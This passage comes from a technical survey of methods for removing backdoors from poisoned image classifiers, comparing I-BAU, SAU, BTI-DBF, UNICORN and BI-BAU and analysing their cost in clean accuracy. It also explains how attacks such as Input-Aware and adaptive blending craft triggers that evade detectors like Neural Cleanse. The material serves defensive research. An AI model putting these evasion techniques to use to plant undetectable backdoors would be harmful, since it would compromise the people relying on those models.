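In a more extreme test, the attacker replaced entire training images with the same cartoon of Hello Kitty and gave it the target label. After three rounds of I-BAU with no norm limit, the network no longer assigned the cartoon to the target class, and accuracy had fallen from 83.82% to 82.12%. But the test involves only one triggered image, so the ASR can only be 0% or 100%, and a small change in the network's output could switch it from one to the other. Zeng and colleagues also tried I-BAU on WaNet and Input-Aware models, whose triggers change each image differently.

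## Unlearning triggers generated for each input

I-BAU searches for one perturbation that works on every image. If the attacker's trigger changes from image to image, such a perturbation may not exist. Several later defences therefore compute a separate perturbation for each clean image, or train a network that can add a trigger to any image.

### How the Input-Aware attack varies its trigger

Nguyen and Tran train a classifier and a generator network together. The generator $g$ produces a pattern for each image $x$, and a second small network produces a mask that determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The attacker keeps the generator to make triggers later.

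During training, each image goes through one of three modes, chosen at random:

- **Attack mode (10% of images).** The image carries its own trigger and has the target class as its label.
- **Cross-trigger mode (10%).** The image carries a trigger drawn for a different image and keeps its correct label.
- **Clean mode (80%).** The image and its label stay as they are.

The cross-trigger mode teaches the classifier to ignore borrowed triggers. An extra loss term keeps the patterns different from each other:

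$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=\frac{\|x-x'\|}{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}$$

This term is large when two different images get similar patterns. If the images are 10 units apart, patterns 5 units apart give a loss of 2, and patterns 1 unit apart give a loss of 10.

On CIFAR-10, the finished classifier correctly labelled 94.65% of clean images and assigned 99.32% of images carrying the trigger generated for them to the target class. It correctly labelled 88.16% of images carrying a trigger generated for another image.

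This seems to defeat any defence that searches for a single pattern. Neural Cleanse, for example, did not flag Nguyen and Tran's models. Without the cross-trigger mode, a trigger generated for one image also worked on others, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor with an anomaly index of 9.43, above the threshold of 2. Without the diversity term, the generator produced the same pattern for every image, so the classifier was trained to assign both the target class and the true class to the same input, and its accuracy never rose above 10%.

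However, the classifier also responds to triggers generated for unseen test images, so it must have learned some general rule for recognising triggers. A perturbation might activate that rule without resembling any particular trigger.

In the literature, "Input-Aware" is the name of an attack. Input-aware unlearning is a defence in which the defender generates a perturbation for each input, whatever type of trigger the attacker used.

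### Shared perturbations against varying triggers

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on one WaNet model and one Input-Aware model, both trained on CIFAR-10. WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image.

| Attack | Accuracy before | ASR before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 94.36% | 99.62% | 92.86% | 10.80% |
| Input-Aware | 87.28% | 99.20% | 86.46% | 9.58% |

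A shared perturbation was enough to stop most of both attacks, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. The remaining ASRs are close to chance, but networks without backdoors would have an ASR of about 1% to 2% at these accuracies, so the triggers probably still had some effect. Zeng and colleagues offer no theory of why a shared perturbation works on triggers generated for each input.

Later results vary widely. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, tested I-BAU and Neural Cleanse on Input-Aware models, and so did Zhu and colleagues. The ASRs after repair, in percent, were:

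| Test | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | 63.36 |
| Wei and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 0.09 | 56.12 |
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.70 | 4.30 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Zhu and colleagues, GTSRB | 0.31 | 14.01 |

Neural Cleanse removed the backdoor in all five tests, although Nguyen and Tran had designed the attack to evade it. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, Neural Cleanse returned the Blended and SIG models unchanged but altered this model's clean accuracy, which suggests that it had flagged a class. Whether the attack evades Neural Cleanse may therefore depend on the implementation. The backdoor was also easy to remove with other defenses in that test, where NAD left an ASR of 1.68% and fine-pruning left 0.04%.

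I-BAU's poor results in Wei and colleagues' tests may have little to do with the varying trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU also left an ASR of 98.31% for BadNets, which uses the same patch on every image.

### Unlearning perturbations that fool both models

Wei and colleagues object that I-BAU assumes the same trigger works on any image, so it has no guarantee against triggers that vary between images. Ordinary adversarial training avoids this assumption because it computes a separate perturbation for each image. If the allowed perturbations include the attacker's trigger, reducing the share of images on which the worst perturbations fool the model also limits the share on which the trigger can.

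But this limit is loose, because a network has many weaknesses that have nothing to do with the backdoor. Training against all of them reduces accuracy, and in Wei and colleagues' example on Tiny ImageNet, it also made the backdoor's success rate fluctuate during the repair. Their method, Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), selects the weaknesses that could belong to the backdoor. It keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and compares its answers with those of the model under repair. Suppose a perturbed picture of a cat makes the model under repair answer "frog":

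| Backdoored model's answer | Could the perturbation be a trigger that still works? |
|---|---|
| Frog | Yes |
| Cat | No, because the backdoored model does not respond to it |
| Dog | No, because the model under repair no longer gives the backdoored model's answer |

A working trigger makes the backdoored model choose the target class. If the trigger still works after the repair, the repaired model chooses that class too, so both models give the same wrong answer. The only exceptions are images on which the trigger failed before the repair, and Wei and colleagues ignore these because the attack success rate (ASR) is usually close to 100%.

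For each clean image $x$ with label $y$, SAU looks for a perturbed version $\tilde x$ that maximises

$$\frac{\lambda_3}{2}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(p_b(\tilde x),y\big)\Big]-\lambda_4\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(\tilde x),\,p_b(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_b$ are the output probabilities of the model under repair and the backdoored model. The cross-entropy terms (CE) favour perturbations that make both models wrong. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how much the two outputs differ, so subtracting it favours perturbations that make them wrong in the same way. Wei and colleagues set $\lambda_3=0.01$ and $\lambda_4=1$, and ran five steps of gradient ascent. On a scale from 0 to 1, each colour value could change by at most 0.2.

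SAU then updates the weights to reduce the ordinary loss on clean images plus

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(\tilde y\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

where $\tilde y$ is the backdoored model's wrong answer. If that answer is "frog" and the model under repair gives "frog" a probability of 0.8, this loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.1, it is only 0.11. The loss falls whether the remaining probability goes to "cat" or to another wrong class.

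In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with 5% clean data, the results for five of the attacks, in percent, were:

| Attack | I-BAU: ASR | SAU: ASR | SAU: clean accuracy | SAU: triggered images recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.21 | 1.53 | 89.31 | 88.81 |
| Blended | 13.99 | 6.14 | 90.96 | 64.89 |
| Input-Aware | 63.36 | 1.27 | 91.59 | 88.54 |
| LF | 21.83 | 4.18 | 90.32 | 81.54 |
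| SIG | 1.28 | 1.67 | 88.56 | 57.96 |

SAU was much more consistent than I-BAU. It did well against the Input-Aware attack, but Neural Cleanse did slightly better with a single pattern, so this result isn't strong evidence for per-image perturbations. Even with 40% of the training data poisoned, SAU reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.72%.

The last column shows that a low ASR does not always mean the network has recovered. After repair with SAU, the SIG model assigned few triggered images to the target class, but it still misclassified 42% of all triggered images. On Tiny ImageNet, SAU reduced the ASR of Blended to 0.06%, yet the network correctly classified only 25.27% of triggered images, compared with 50.30% of clean ones. Both triggers cover the whole picture, so they might also cause errors in a network without a backdoor. SAU's loss could also contribute, since any prediction that differs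 from the backdoored model's satisfies it.

SAU worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the limit on SAU's perturbation, which can change a colour value by at most 0.2. WaNet's largest change to a colour value averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because the white square in BadNets can change a dark pixel by almost 1, and SAU removed BadNets on both datasets. Apparently, a perturbation smaller than the trigger can produce a similar enough response in the network for some triggers but not for others.

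### Training a network to produce triggers

BTI-DBF, a 2024 method, trains a generator to produce triggers and then trains the classifier on the generated images with their correct labels. It starts by separating the network's ordinary features from those of the backdoor. As *BAN* (2024) describes this step, the defender looks for a mask $m$ over the features $z(x)$ in a late layer:

$$\min_m\;\mathcal{L}\big(h(z(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(h(z(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)$$

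where $h$ is the rest of the network. The features under the mask should be enough to recognise the image, and the remaining features should be useless for this. BTI-DBF treats the remainder as the backdoor's features. It then trains the generator to change an image so that its ordinary features stay nearly the same and its backdoor features change as much as possible. The defender does not need to know the target class.

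The separation can fail because nothing limits the size of the mask. According to *BAN*, the mask tends to fill with ones, since this makes the first loss small and the second large. No features are then left for the backdoor. *BAN*, which also proposes a defence, replaces this step with its own way of separating the features and reports better results.

The quality of the generated triggers also depends on the attack. *REFINE* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF reconstructed the BadNets trigger well, but its reconstruction of the Blended trigger was very different from the real one. Training on a poor reconstruction may damage ordinary features and leave the backdoor largely intact.

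Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, take a different approach, based on the idea that a trigger which looks different in every image, such as WaNet's warp, may be constant after a suitable transformation. They extend Neural Cleanse's formula to

$$\tilde x=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ transforms the image, $m$ and $t$ are a mask and a pattern in the transformed space, and $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into an image. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is Neural Cleanse's formula. UNICORN uses one neural network for $\phi$ and another for its inverse, and optimises both together with the mask and the pattern. It repeats the search for every possible target class.

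Networks this flexible could find many transformations that fool the classifier without using the backdoor, so UNICORN adds several constraints:

- Transforming an image and then reversing the transformation must return nearly the original image.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the transformed space.
- The altered image must remain visually similar to the original.
- A small set of internal activations must be enough to produce the target class, whatever else the image contains.

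To check the last constraint, UNICORN combines about 10% of the activations from a triggered image with the remaining activations from a different, clean image. If the classifier still chooses the target class, the selected activations override the rest. Removing this constraint lowered the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 94.25% to 64.56%.

With ten clean images per class, UNICORN's reconstructions were much more effective than Neural Cleanse's on triggers that are not fixed pixel patterns. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the share of images that each reconstructed trigger sent to the target class was:

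| Attack | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| WaNet | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels | 55.83% | 99.33% |

These figures measure whether the reconstructed trigger works, not whether it matches the attacker's. UNICORN reconstructs triggers, which is only the first step of a repair, and Wang, Mei and colleagues did not retrain the classifiers on them. The eight attacks they tested did not include Input-Aware, which may be a harder case because a neural network, rather than a simple transformation, generates its trigger from each image.

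### Low orthogonality

A backdoor is hard to separate from ordinary recognition when its trigger shares features with the target class. Researchers describe this in terms of orthogonality. The network learns clean classification and the backdoor as two tasks with the same weights. Each task's gradient is the direction of weight change that increases its loss fastest, and the tasks are orthogonal if their gradients are at right angles. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified orthogonality as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks.

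When orthogonality is low, unlearning the backdoor also damages clean classification. Suppose a network has two weights and a clean gradient of (1, 0). To unlearn the backdoor, the defender moves the weights along the backdoor's gradient, which makes the attacker's answer less likely. If that gradient is (0, 1), a small step doesn't change the clean loss. If it is (0.8, 0.6), a step of length 0.1 increases the clean loss by about 0.08.

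Zhu and colleagues classify Refool, SIG and Narcissus as low-orthogonality attacks. All three can poison images of the target class without changing their labels, so the network trains on the trigger and the class's own features together.

### Generating images that resemble real triggered ones

Zhu and colleagues' method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), treats unlearning as a third task, which follows clean classification and the backdoor. A network that learns a new task can forget an older one, and it forgets more when the two tasks affect the weights in similar ways. The unlearning task should therefore be aligned with the backdoor and orthogonal to clean classification. From this, they derive two conditions that each generated image should meet:

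1. The backdoored model assigns it to the target class.
2. A clean model would still give it its true label.

Real triggered images meet both conditions. A picture of a cat changed so much that it looks like a frog may meet the first but not the second, and training the network to classify it as a cat would teach it a mistake.

The derivation assumes that the network's outputs change linearly with its weights and that the backdoor is orthogonal to the clean task. The second assumption fails for the attacks that are hardest to remove, so the theory is only a rough guide.

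**The inner step.** The defender has no clean model for checking the second condition. BI-BAU uses the model under repair instead, and alternates between generating images and updating this model. As the repair progresses, the model should become a better substitute for the clean one. In the targeted version, the perturbation maximises

$$-\mathrm{CE}\big(f_b(\tilde x),y_t\big)-\lambda_1\ell_{\text{kd}}+\lambda_2\ell_{\text{prior}}$$

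where $f_b$ is the backdoored model and $y_t$ the target class. The first term enforces the first condition. The second, a distillation loss, enforces the second condition by keeping the repaired model's answer on the perturbed image close to the true label and to the backdoored model's answer on the original image. The third term is

$$\ell_{\text{prior}}=\big\langle z(\tilde x)-z(x),\;w_b-w\big\rangle-\cos\!\Big(\beta+k\frac{\pi}{2}\Big)$$

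where $z$ is the network's feature vector just before the last layer, and $w_b$ and $w$ are the last layer's weights in the backdoored model and the model under repair. The inner product is large when the perturbation changes the features in the direction that Zhu and colleagues use as an estimate of the backdoor's. The angle $\beta$ lies between this change and the image's original features, and $k$ sets its preferred size. With $k=1$, the cosine term favours a right angle, which disturbs the original features least. With $k=0$, it favours 180°, where the perturbation works directly against them. A smaller $k$ therefore targets the backdoor more aggressively but preserves less of the image's ordinary content.

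At the start of the repair, the two models are identical ($w_b=w$), so the first two terms require the same network to give both the target class and the true label, and the inner product is zero. The inner step can only work as intended once the first updates have made the models different.

**The outer step.** BI-BAU then updates the weights $\theta$ to reduce the ordinary loss on clean images plus

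$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\frac{\gamma_1}{1+d^\top F_u d}+\gamma_2\,d^\top F_c d,\qquad d=\theta_b-\theta$$

Unlike SAU's loss, this loss explicitly requires the correct label for the perturbed image. The matrix $F_u$ measures how sensitive the model's output is to each weight on the generated images, and $F_c$ measures the same on the clean images. The last two terms encourage changes to weights that matter for the generated images and discourage changes to weights that matter for the clean images.

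Suppose a weight has a sensitivity of 100 on clean images and 1 on generated images, and both $\gamma$ values are 1. Changing this weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the last term and reduces the middle term only from 1 to 0.99. If the sensitivities are swapped, the same change adds 0.01 to the last term and reduces the middle term from 1 to 0.5. Training therefore favours changing weights with higher sensitivity on generated images than on clean ones.

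**Targeted and untargeted versions.** The targeted version requires the defender to know the target class. The untargeted version replaces the first inner term with $+\mathrm{CE}(f_b(\tilde x),y)$, which favours any wrong answer from the backdoored model. It suits a defender who knows nothing about the attack.

### The comparison on eight attacks

Zhu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 5% clean data. The eight attacks included ISSBA, which makes a different invisible trigger for each image. Before repair, the mean ASR was 99.64% and the mean accuracy 89.91%. The ASRs after repair, in percent, were:

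| Attack | I-BAU | SAU | BTI-DBF | BI-BAU, targeted | BI-BAU, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.50 | 2.40 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.10 |
| Blended | 46.40 | 8.00 | 5.60 | 3.80 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 2.80 | 1.82 | 8.88 | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| Refool | 12.30 | 3.10 | 20.60 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Input-Aware | 4.30 | 6.80 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 0.60 |
| ISSBA | 9.60 | 12.10 | 9.50 | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| SIG | 93.62 | 35.22 | 83.26 | 6.26 | 0.51 |
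| Narcissus | 99.68 | 10.30 | 1.44 | 15.08 | 2.24 |
| Mean ASR | 33.77 | 9.96 | 16.83 | 4.80 | 1.41 |
| *Mean clean accuracy* | 86.78 | 83.82 | 85.12 | 85.57 | 85.60 |

Untargeted BI-BAU had the lowest mean ASR and was also more accurate than SAU and BTI-DBF. I-BAU was the most accurate of these methods, but it barely weakened two backdoors. Surprisingly, BI-BAU did better without knowing the target class than with it, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain why.

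BI-BAU succeeded on the hardest attacks but reduced accuracy more in those cases, as expected when orthogonality is low. The untargeted version reduced accuracy by 10.5 points on SIG and 8.9 points on Narcissus, compared with an average of 2.6 points on the other six attacks.

BI-BAU also had an advantage a real defender would not have, because Zhu and colleagues chose its settings according to the type of attack. They used $k=0.8$ for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG and Narcissus. For these three low-orthogonality attacks, they also reduced $\gamma_2$, the weight that protects clean accuracy, from 1 to 0.01 and raised the learning rate fivefold. Using these settings for every attack might remove more backdoors, but it would probably also reduce accuracy further on models whose backdoors are easier to remove.

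Individual figures in the table may also be unreliable. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same type of network and dataset, BTI-DBF left an ASR of 82.60% on Blended instead of 5.60%. The paper's text gives BTI-DBF's ASR on Narcissus as 80.88%, but its results table lists that figure for Neural Cleanse and 1.44% for BTI-DBF.

BI-BAU's lead was smaller on other datasets:

| Method | Tiny ImageNet: ASR | Tiny ImageNet: accuracy | GTSRB: ASR | GTSRB: accuracy |
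|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.35% | 47.20% | 86.80% | 96.66% |
| I-BAU | 46.45% | 37.00% | 39.93% | 95.61% |
| SAU | 21.96% | 37.84% | 12.10% | 94.88% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.40% | 41.15% | 6.91% | 97.15% |
| BI-BAU, untargeted | 1.90% | 39.78% | 3.53% | 93.87% |

On Tiny ImageNet, BTI-DBF was slightly better than BI-BAU on both measures. On GTSRB, with a VGG19 network and without Narcissus, BI-BAU removed more of the backdoors but was 3.3 points less accurate.

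### How much the extra terms contribute

BI-BAU adds several terms to ordinary per-image adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues tested what these terms contribute on four of the CIFAR-10 attacks:

| Attack | Adversarial training alone: ASR | BI-BAU: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.30% | 1.90% |
| Refool | 0.30% | 0.80% |
| Input-Aware | 2.70% | 1.10% |
| ISSBA | 1.00% | 2.60% |
| Mean ASR | 5.32% | 1.60% |
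| *Mean clean accuracy* | 85.12% | 84.16% |

Adversarial training alone reduced the ASR of three attacks to between 0.3% and 2.7%. Most of BI-BAU's advantage in mean ASR came from BadNets. The extra terms mattered far more when Zhu and colleagues tried to reactivate the repaired models' backdoors. This experiment did not include SIG or Narcissus, so it doesn't show which part of BI-BAU made it succeed against those two attacks.

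The terms that target the backdoor and those that protect accuracy balance each other. With only the terms that target the backdoor, the mean ASR was 3.00%, but accuracy fell to 80.82%. With only the protective terms, accuracy was 87.08%, but the mean ASR was 10.15%, twice the ASR of plain adversarial training.

Twenty epochs on the ResNet-18 took 418 seconds with BI-BAU and 308 seconds with standard training. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF, which reconstruct triggers before they repair the model, were the slowest methods in Zhu and colleagues' timings.

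### Varying triggers and overlapping features

In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, I-BAU reduced the ASRs of the three attacks whose pixel changes vary between images (WaNet, Input-Aware and ISSBA) to between 2.8% and 9.6%. It failed on SIG and Narcissus, which add the same signal to every image. I-BAU searches for exactly this form of trigger, so the form of the perturbation can't explain the failure. A more likely reason is that these triggers overlap with the target class's own features.

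Generating a perturbation for each image does not solve the overlap problem by itself. On SIG, SAU still left an ASR of 35.22%. BTI-DBF left 83.26%, which is expected because it relies on separating ordinary features from backdoor features.

Zhu and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB complicate this conclusion. I-BAU again failed on SIG, with ASRs of 86.19% and 65.48%, but it also failed on WaNet, with ASRs of 78.70% and 66.98%. A trigger with varying pixel changes can therefore also be a serious obstacle.

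Wei and colleagues found the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, where I-BAU left 63.36% on Input-Aware but only 1.28% on SIG. Their SIG model was unusual because they poisoned 10% of the training data. SIG only alters images of the target class, and each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the data, so every training image of that class carried the trigger. The network's accuracy was only 84.48% before repair and rose under most of the repairs. The clean set may therefore have taught the network to recognise this class without the trigger for the first time. Zhu and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the class, so their network learned from images with and without the trigger together. This difference in poisoning could explain the SIG results, but not I-BAU's failure on Input-Aware.

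An attacker can also create overlap deliberately. Zhu and colleagues modified two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, by training the network during poisoning to give triggered images nearly the same internal features as clean images of the target class. Both attacks already leave some triggered images with their correct labels. BI-BAU still reduced the ASRs to 2.30% and 9.60%, but accuracy fell from about 92% to 75% in both cases.

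## What removal costs in clean accuracy

BI-BAU's 17-point loss on Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch is measured in the usual way, as the poisoned model's clean accuracy before the repair minus its clean accuracy afterwards. This difference combines the effect of removing the backdoor with other effects. A repair can harm any model, including one that never had a backdoor, and it can harm a poisoned model more or less than a healthy one. Starting accuracy also matters, because a poorly trained model can gain accuracy from the extra training, which hides the harm.

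### The never-poisoned twin

To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues trained a second model with the same recipe, random seed and learning-rate schedule as the poisoned one, but without a working backdoor. They then applied the same repair to it. Any accuracy this model loses is damage that the repair does even when there is no backdoor to remove. They call this loss the tare, after the weight of the empty container that a scale subtracts.

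Let $P$ and $P'$ be the poisoned model's clean accuracy before and after the repair, and $T$ and $T'$ the twin's. Then

$$\underbrace{P-P'}_{\text{reported cost}}=\underbrace{(T-T')}_{\text{tare}}+\underbrace{\big[(P-P')-(T-T')\big]}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction is whatever the poisoned model loses beyond the twin's loss. For NAD on BadNets, the averages over eleven pairs of CIFAR-10 models were:

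| | Before NAD | After NAD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 91.64% | 89.54% | 2.10 points |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 93.38% | 0.33 points |

The reported 2.10-point drop in clean accuracy consists of a tare of 0.33 points, which the twin also lost, and an interaction of 1.77 points, which is the poisoned model's additional loss. The poisoned model was about 2.1 points below its twin before removal and about 3.8 points below it afterward.

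Xu and colleagues trained most of the twins on a few triggered images because BackdoorBench, which supplied the training code, does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. They usually poisoned ten of the 50,000 training images, but only one for Blended, where ten were enough to start a backdoor. They also bypassed the restriction and trained 15 twins with no poisoned images, which changed the average tare by at most 0.35 points.

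Researchers rarely run this kind of control. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. Only about 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report the accuracy of a backdoor-free model after the defence, and they included such runs in their own experiments. The twin adds a matched starting point, so a researcher can calculate the loss in accuracy as well as the final accuracy.

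### Seven defences on BadNets

Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench's code, a PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% poisoned data, and repeated the whole experiment with eleven seeds. The table gives the average drop in clean accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Defence | Tare | Reported cost | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.13 [0.06, 0.21] | 1.01 [0.84, 1.19] | 0.88 [0.68, 1.08] |
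| NAD | 0.33 [0.24, 0.42] | 2.10 [1.89, 2.30] | 1.77 [1.52, 2.02] |
| Fine-pruning | 1.05 [0.84, 1.25] | −0.22 [−0.36, −0.08] | −1.27 [−1.60, −0.93] |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.31 [0.10, 2.51] | 1.53 [0.99, 2.07] | 0.22 [−0.85, 1.29] |
| ANP | 2.49 [0.39, 4.60] | 6.50 [5.73, 7.27] | 4.01 [1.69, 6.32] |
| SAU | 2.70 [2.31, 3.08] | 1.39 [1.11, 1.67] | −1.31 [−1.80, −0.82] |
| I-BAU | 5.70 [3.99, 7.42] | 3.85 [3.05, 4.66] | −1.85 [−3.93, 0.23] |

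All seven defences lowered the twins' accuracy on average. The figures for Neural Cleanse cover only the eight models from which it removed the backdoor, while the other defences removed it from all eleven.

Fine-tuning and NAD barely reduced the accuracy of a clean model. Most of their reported accuracy loss appeared only on the poisoned models. However, both methods are mild at these settings, and together with fine-pruning they removed only one of 69 harder backdoors, so their small accuracy loss is little advantage against those backdoors.

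SAU and I-BAU lower a healthy model's clean accuracy more than their reported figures suggest, nearly twice as much in SAU's case. SAU lowered the healthy twins from 93.71% to about 91.0% and the poisoned models from 91.64% to about 90.3%. I-BAU left both groups close to 88%. The poisoned models lost less accuracy because they started lower.

Adversarial unlearning itself seems to cause most of the accuracy loss when SAU is applied to models without backdoors. On five such models trained with WaNet's recipe and a normal learning-rate schedule, SAU lowered accuracy by 2.88 points. Plain fine-tuning at SAU's low learning rate lowered the accuracy of such models by only 0.45 points over 50 epochs. This fits the older finding that training against per-image perturbations lowers clean accuracy even in networks without backdoors.

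The split between tare and interaction also depends on the set-up. When Xu and colleagues ran NAD on their own ResNet-18 models, with 5% poisoned data, the reported drop in clean accuracy was 1.49 points and the tare was 1.64, so the twins lost slightly more than the poisoned models. In BackdoorBench's set-up, by contrast, most of NAD's drop appeared only on the poisoned models. For fine-tuning and fine-pruning on Xu and colleagues' models, the tare made up 2.49 points of the average reported drop of 2.51.

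### Why the interaction is not the price of erasure

The interaction, which is what remains after subtracting the tare, does not measure how much erasing the backdoor reduces clean accuracy. Some interactions in the table are negative, including −1.31 points for SAU, and erasing a backdoor is unlikely to have raised clean accuracy by that much.

If the two models differ in clean accuracy before repair, that gap can produce an interaction even when the repair does nothing to the backdoor. Suppose a repair leaves every model at 91%. A clean twin that starts at 94% loses 3 points and a poisoned model that starts at 92% loses 1, so the interaction (the poisoned model's loss minus the twin's) is −2 points.

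Correcting for the gap requires knowing how much a lower starting accuracy changes the drop in clean accuracy when there is no backdoor. Xu and colleagues tried to measure this by deliberately training worse models without backdoors, either by giving some training images wrong labels or by using only part of the data. They then ran fine-tuning and fine-pruning on these models and on normally trained counterparts. Because neither kind of model had a backdoor, any difference in how much accuracy they lost had to come from the lower starting accuracy.

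| How they lowered accuracy | Gap before repair | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% wrong labels | 0.38 points | −0.28 [−0.63, 0.08] |
| 3% wrong labels | 1.21 points | −0.65 [−1.09, −0.21] |
| 90% of the training data | 0.38 points | 0.01 [−0.40, 0.42] |
| 75% of the training data | 1.12 points | 0.25 [−0.18, 0.67] |

Wrong labels produced a negative interaction, because the repair undid much of the damage. Missing data produced an interaction near zero or slightly above it. The correction therefore depends on the cause of the gap as well as its size. Poisoning behaved more like missing data in that the repairs did not close the gap it left, but this is not enough to treat the two as equivalent.

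The choice of correction greatly affects the result. BackdoorBench's poisoned BadNets models start 2.06 points below their twins. Extending the wrong-label results to a gap of this size raises NAD's interaction from 1.77 to 2.90 points, more than its total reported accuracy loss, while extending the missing-data results lowers it to 1.35. The interaction for fine-tuning, NAD and ANP stays positive under every correction that Xu and colleagues considered, but for SAU and I-BAU its sign depends on the correction. They therefore publish the tare next to the reported loss and do not calculate how much accuracy is lost to erasure itself.

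### Repairs that seem to raise accuracy

Fine-tuning and NAD appear to improve the clean accuracy of some BackdoorBench models while repairing them. Xu and colleagues traced most of this gain to how BackdoorBench trains the models before the repair.

Training usually starts with a high learning rate and then lowers it so that the weights can settle. BackdoorBench lowers it gradually over 100 epochs for most attacks. For WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP (the colour-reducing BppAttack), it schedules cuts at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400, but training stops after 100 epochs, so the rate never falls. The attacks' original code uses the same schedule but trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs. In BackdoorBench's public results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at poisoning rates up to 5%, these three attacks had the least accurate models in 30 of 31 comparisons.

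To test whether the schedule causes the gain, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The last three columns give the tare in points. A negative value means the repair raised the twin's accuracy.

| Training recipe | Twin before repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, no decay (as supplied) | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 |
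| WaNet, with decay | 94.18% | +0.51 | +0.86 | +0.99 |
| BadNets, with decay (as supplied) | 93.71% | +0.13 | +1.05 | +0.33 |
| BadNets, no decay | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 |

The learning-rate schedule, not the attack, predicted whether the tare was a gain or a loss in 131 of the 132 individual runs. The exception was a gain of 0.03 points. The twins have no backdoor, so removing one cannot explain their gains. On the poisoned WaNet models, the average reported cost of the three repairs went from −3.07 points to −0.25 points once the learning rate decayed normally.

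Fine-tuning brought all four groups of twins to nearly the same accuracy, between 93.4% and 93.7%, although they had started as much as 3.1 points apart. The accuracy a healthy model loses to fine-tuning is therefore roughly its starting accuracy minus 93.5%. NAD had the same effect. SAU also brought the twins to a stable level, but a lower one, near 91.4%. The twins trained without decay started near that level, so SAU seemed to cause them no loss of accuracy (−0.15 points for WaNet).

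I-BAU had no such level. Its tare on the BadNets recipe was 5.70 points with decay and only 0.26 without it. The healthy models trained without decay started with lower accuracy but finished higher, at about 91% compared with 88%. Xu and colleagues could not explain this, and the lower start accounts for at most half of the difference in tare. I-BAU therefore looks as if it removes almost no clean accuracy from BackdoorBench's WaNet models and much more from its BadNets models, mainly because of a training setting unrelated to either trigger.

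The effect was larger on CIFAR-100. NAD raised the accuracy of WaNet's twins by 4.11 points without learning-rate decay, but had no measurable effect with decay (a drop of 0.45 points, with an interval that includes zero). The effect also appeared in the BackdoorBox toolkit, whose WaNet recipe normally lowers the learning rate late in a 200-epoch run. Xu and colleagues stopped the run at 100 epochs, before the rate fell. Fine-tuning at the toolkit's default settings then raised the poisoned models' clean accuracy by 8.24 points but did not remove the backdoor from any of them.

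A defender who receives an under-trained model does gain accuracy from the repair, and an attacker who controls the training could well deliver such a model. But the gain doesn't come from removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found two whose claims of little or no loss in clean accuracy depend on these under-trained models. One is the paper on CGD, the CLIP-based method, and the other proposes TSBD, a 2024 repair method. The TSBD paper reports an average accuracy of 91.34% before repair and 91.70% after. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on WaNet's twins, it raised accuracy by 1.11 points without decay and lowered it by 2.59 points with decay.

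### A rating that ignores gains

BackdoorBench is large enough for such a setting to affect many comparisons. Wu and colleagues implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences and evaluated 11,492 combinations across four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates. The benchmark's papers combine attack success and accuracy into one number, the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta A)-\max(0,\Delta Q)+1}{2}$$

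Here $\Delta A$ is the fall in the ASR and $\Delta Q$ the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. Suppose three repairs all reduce the ASR from 95% to 5%, so that $\Delta A=0.90$:

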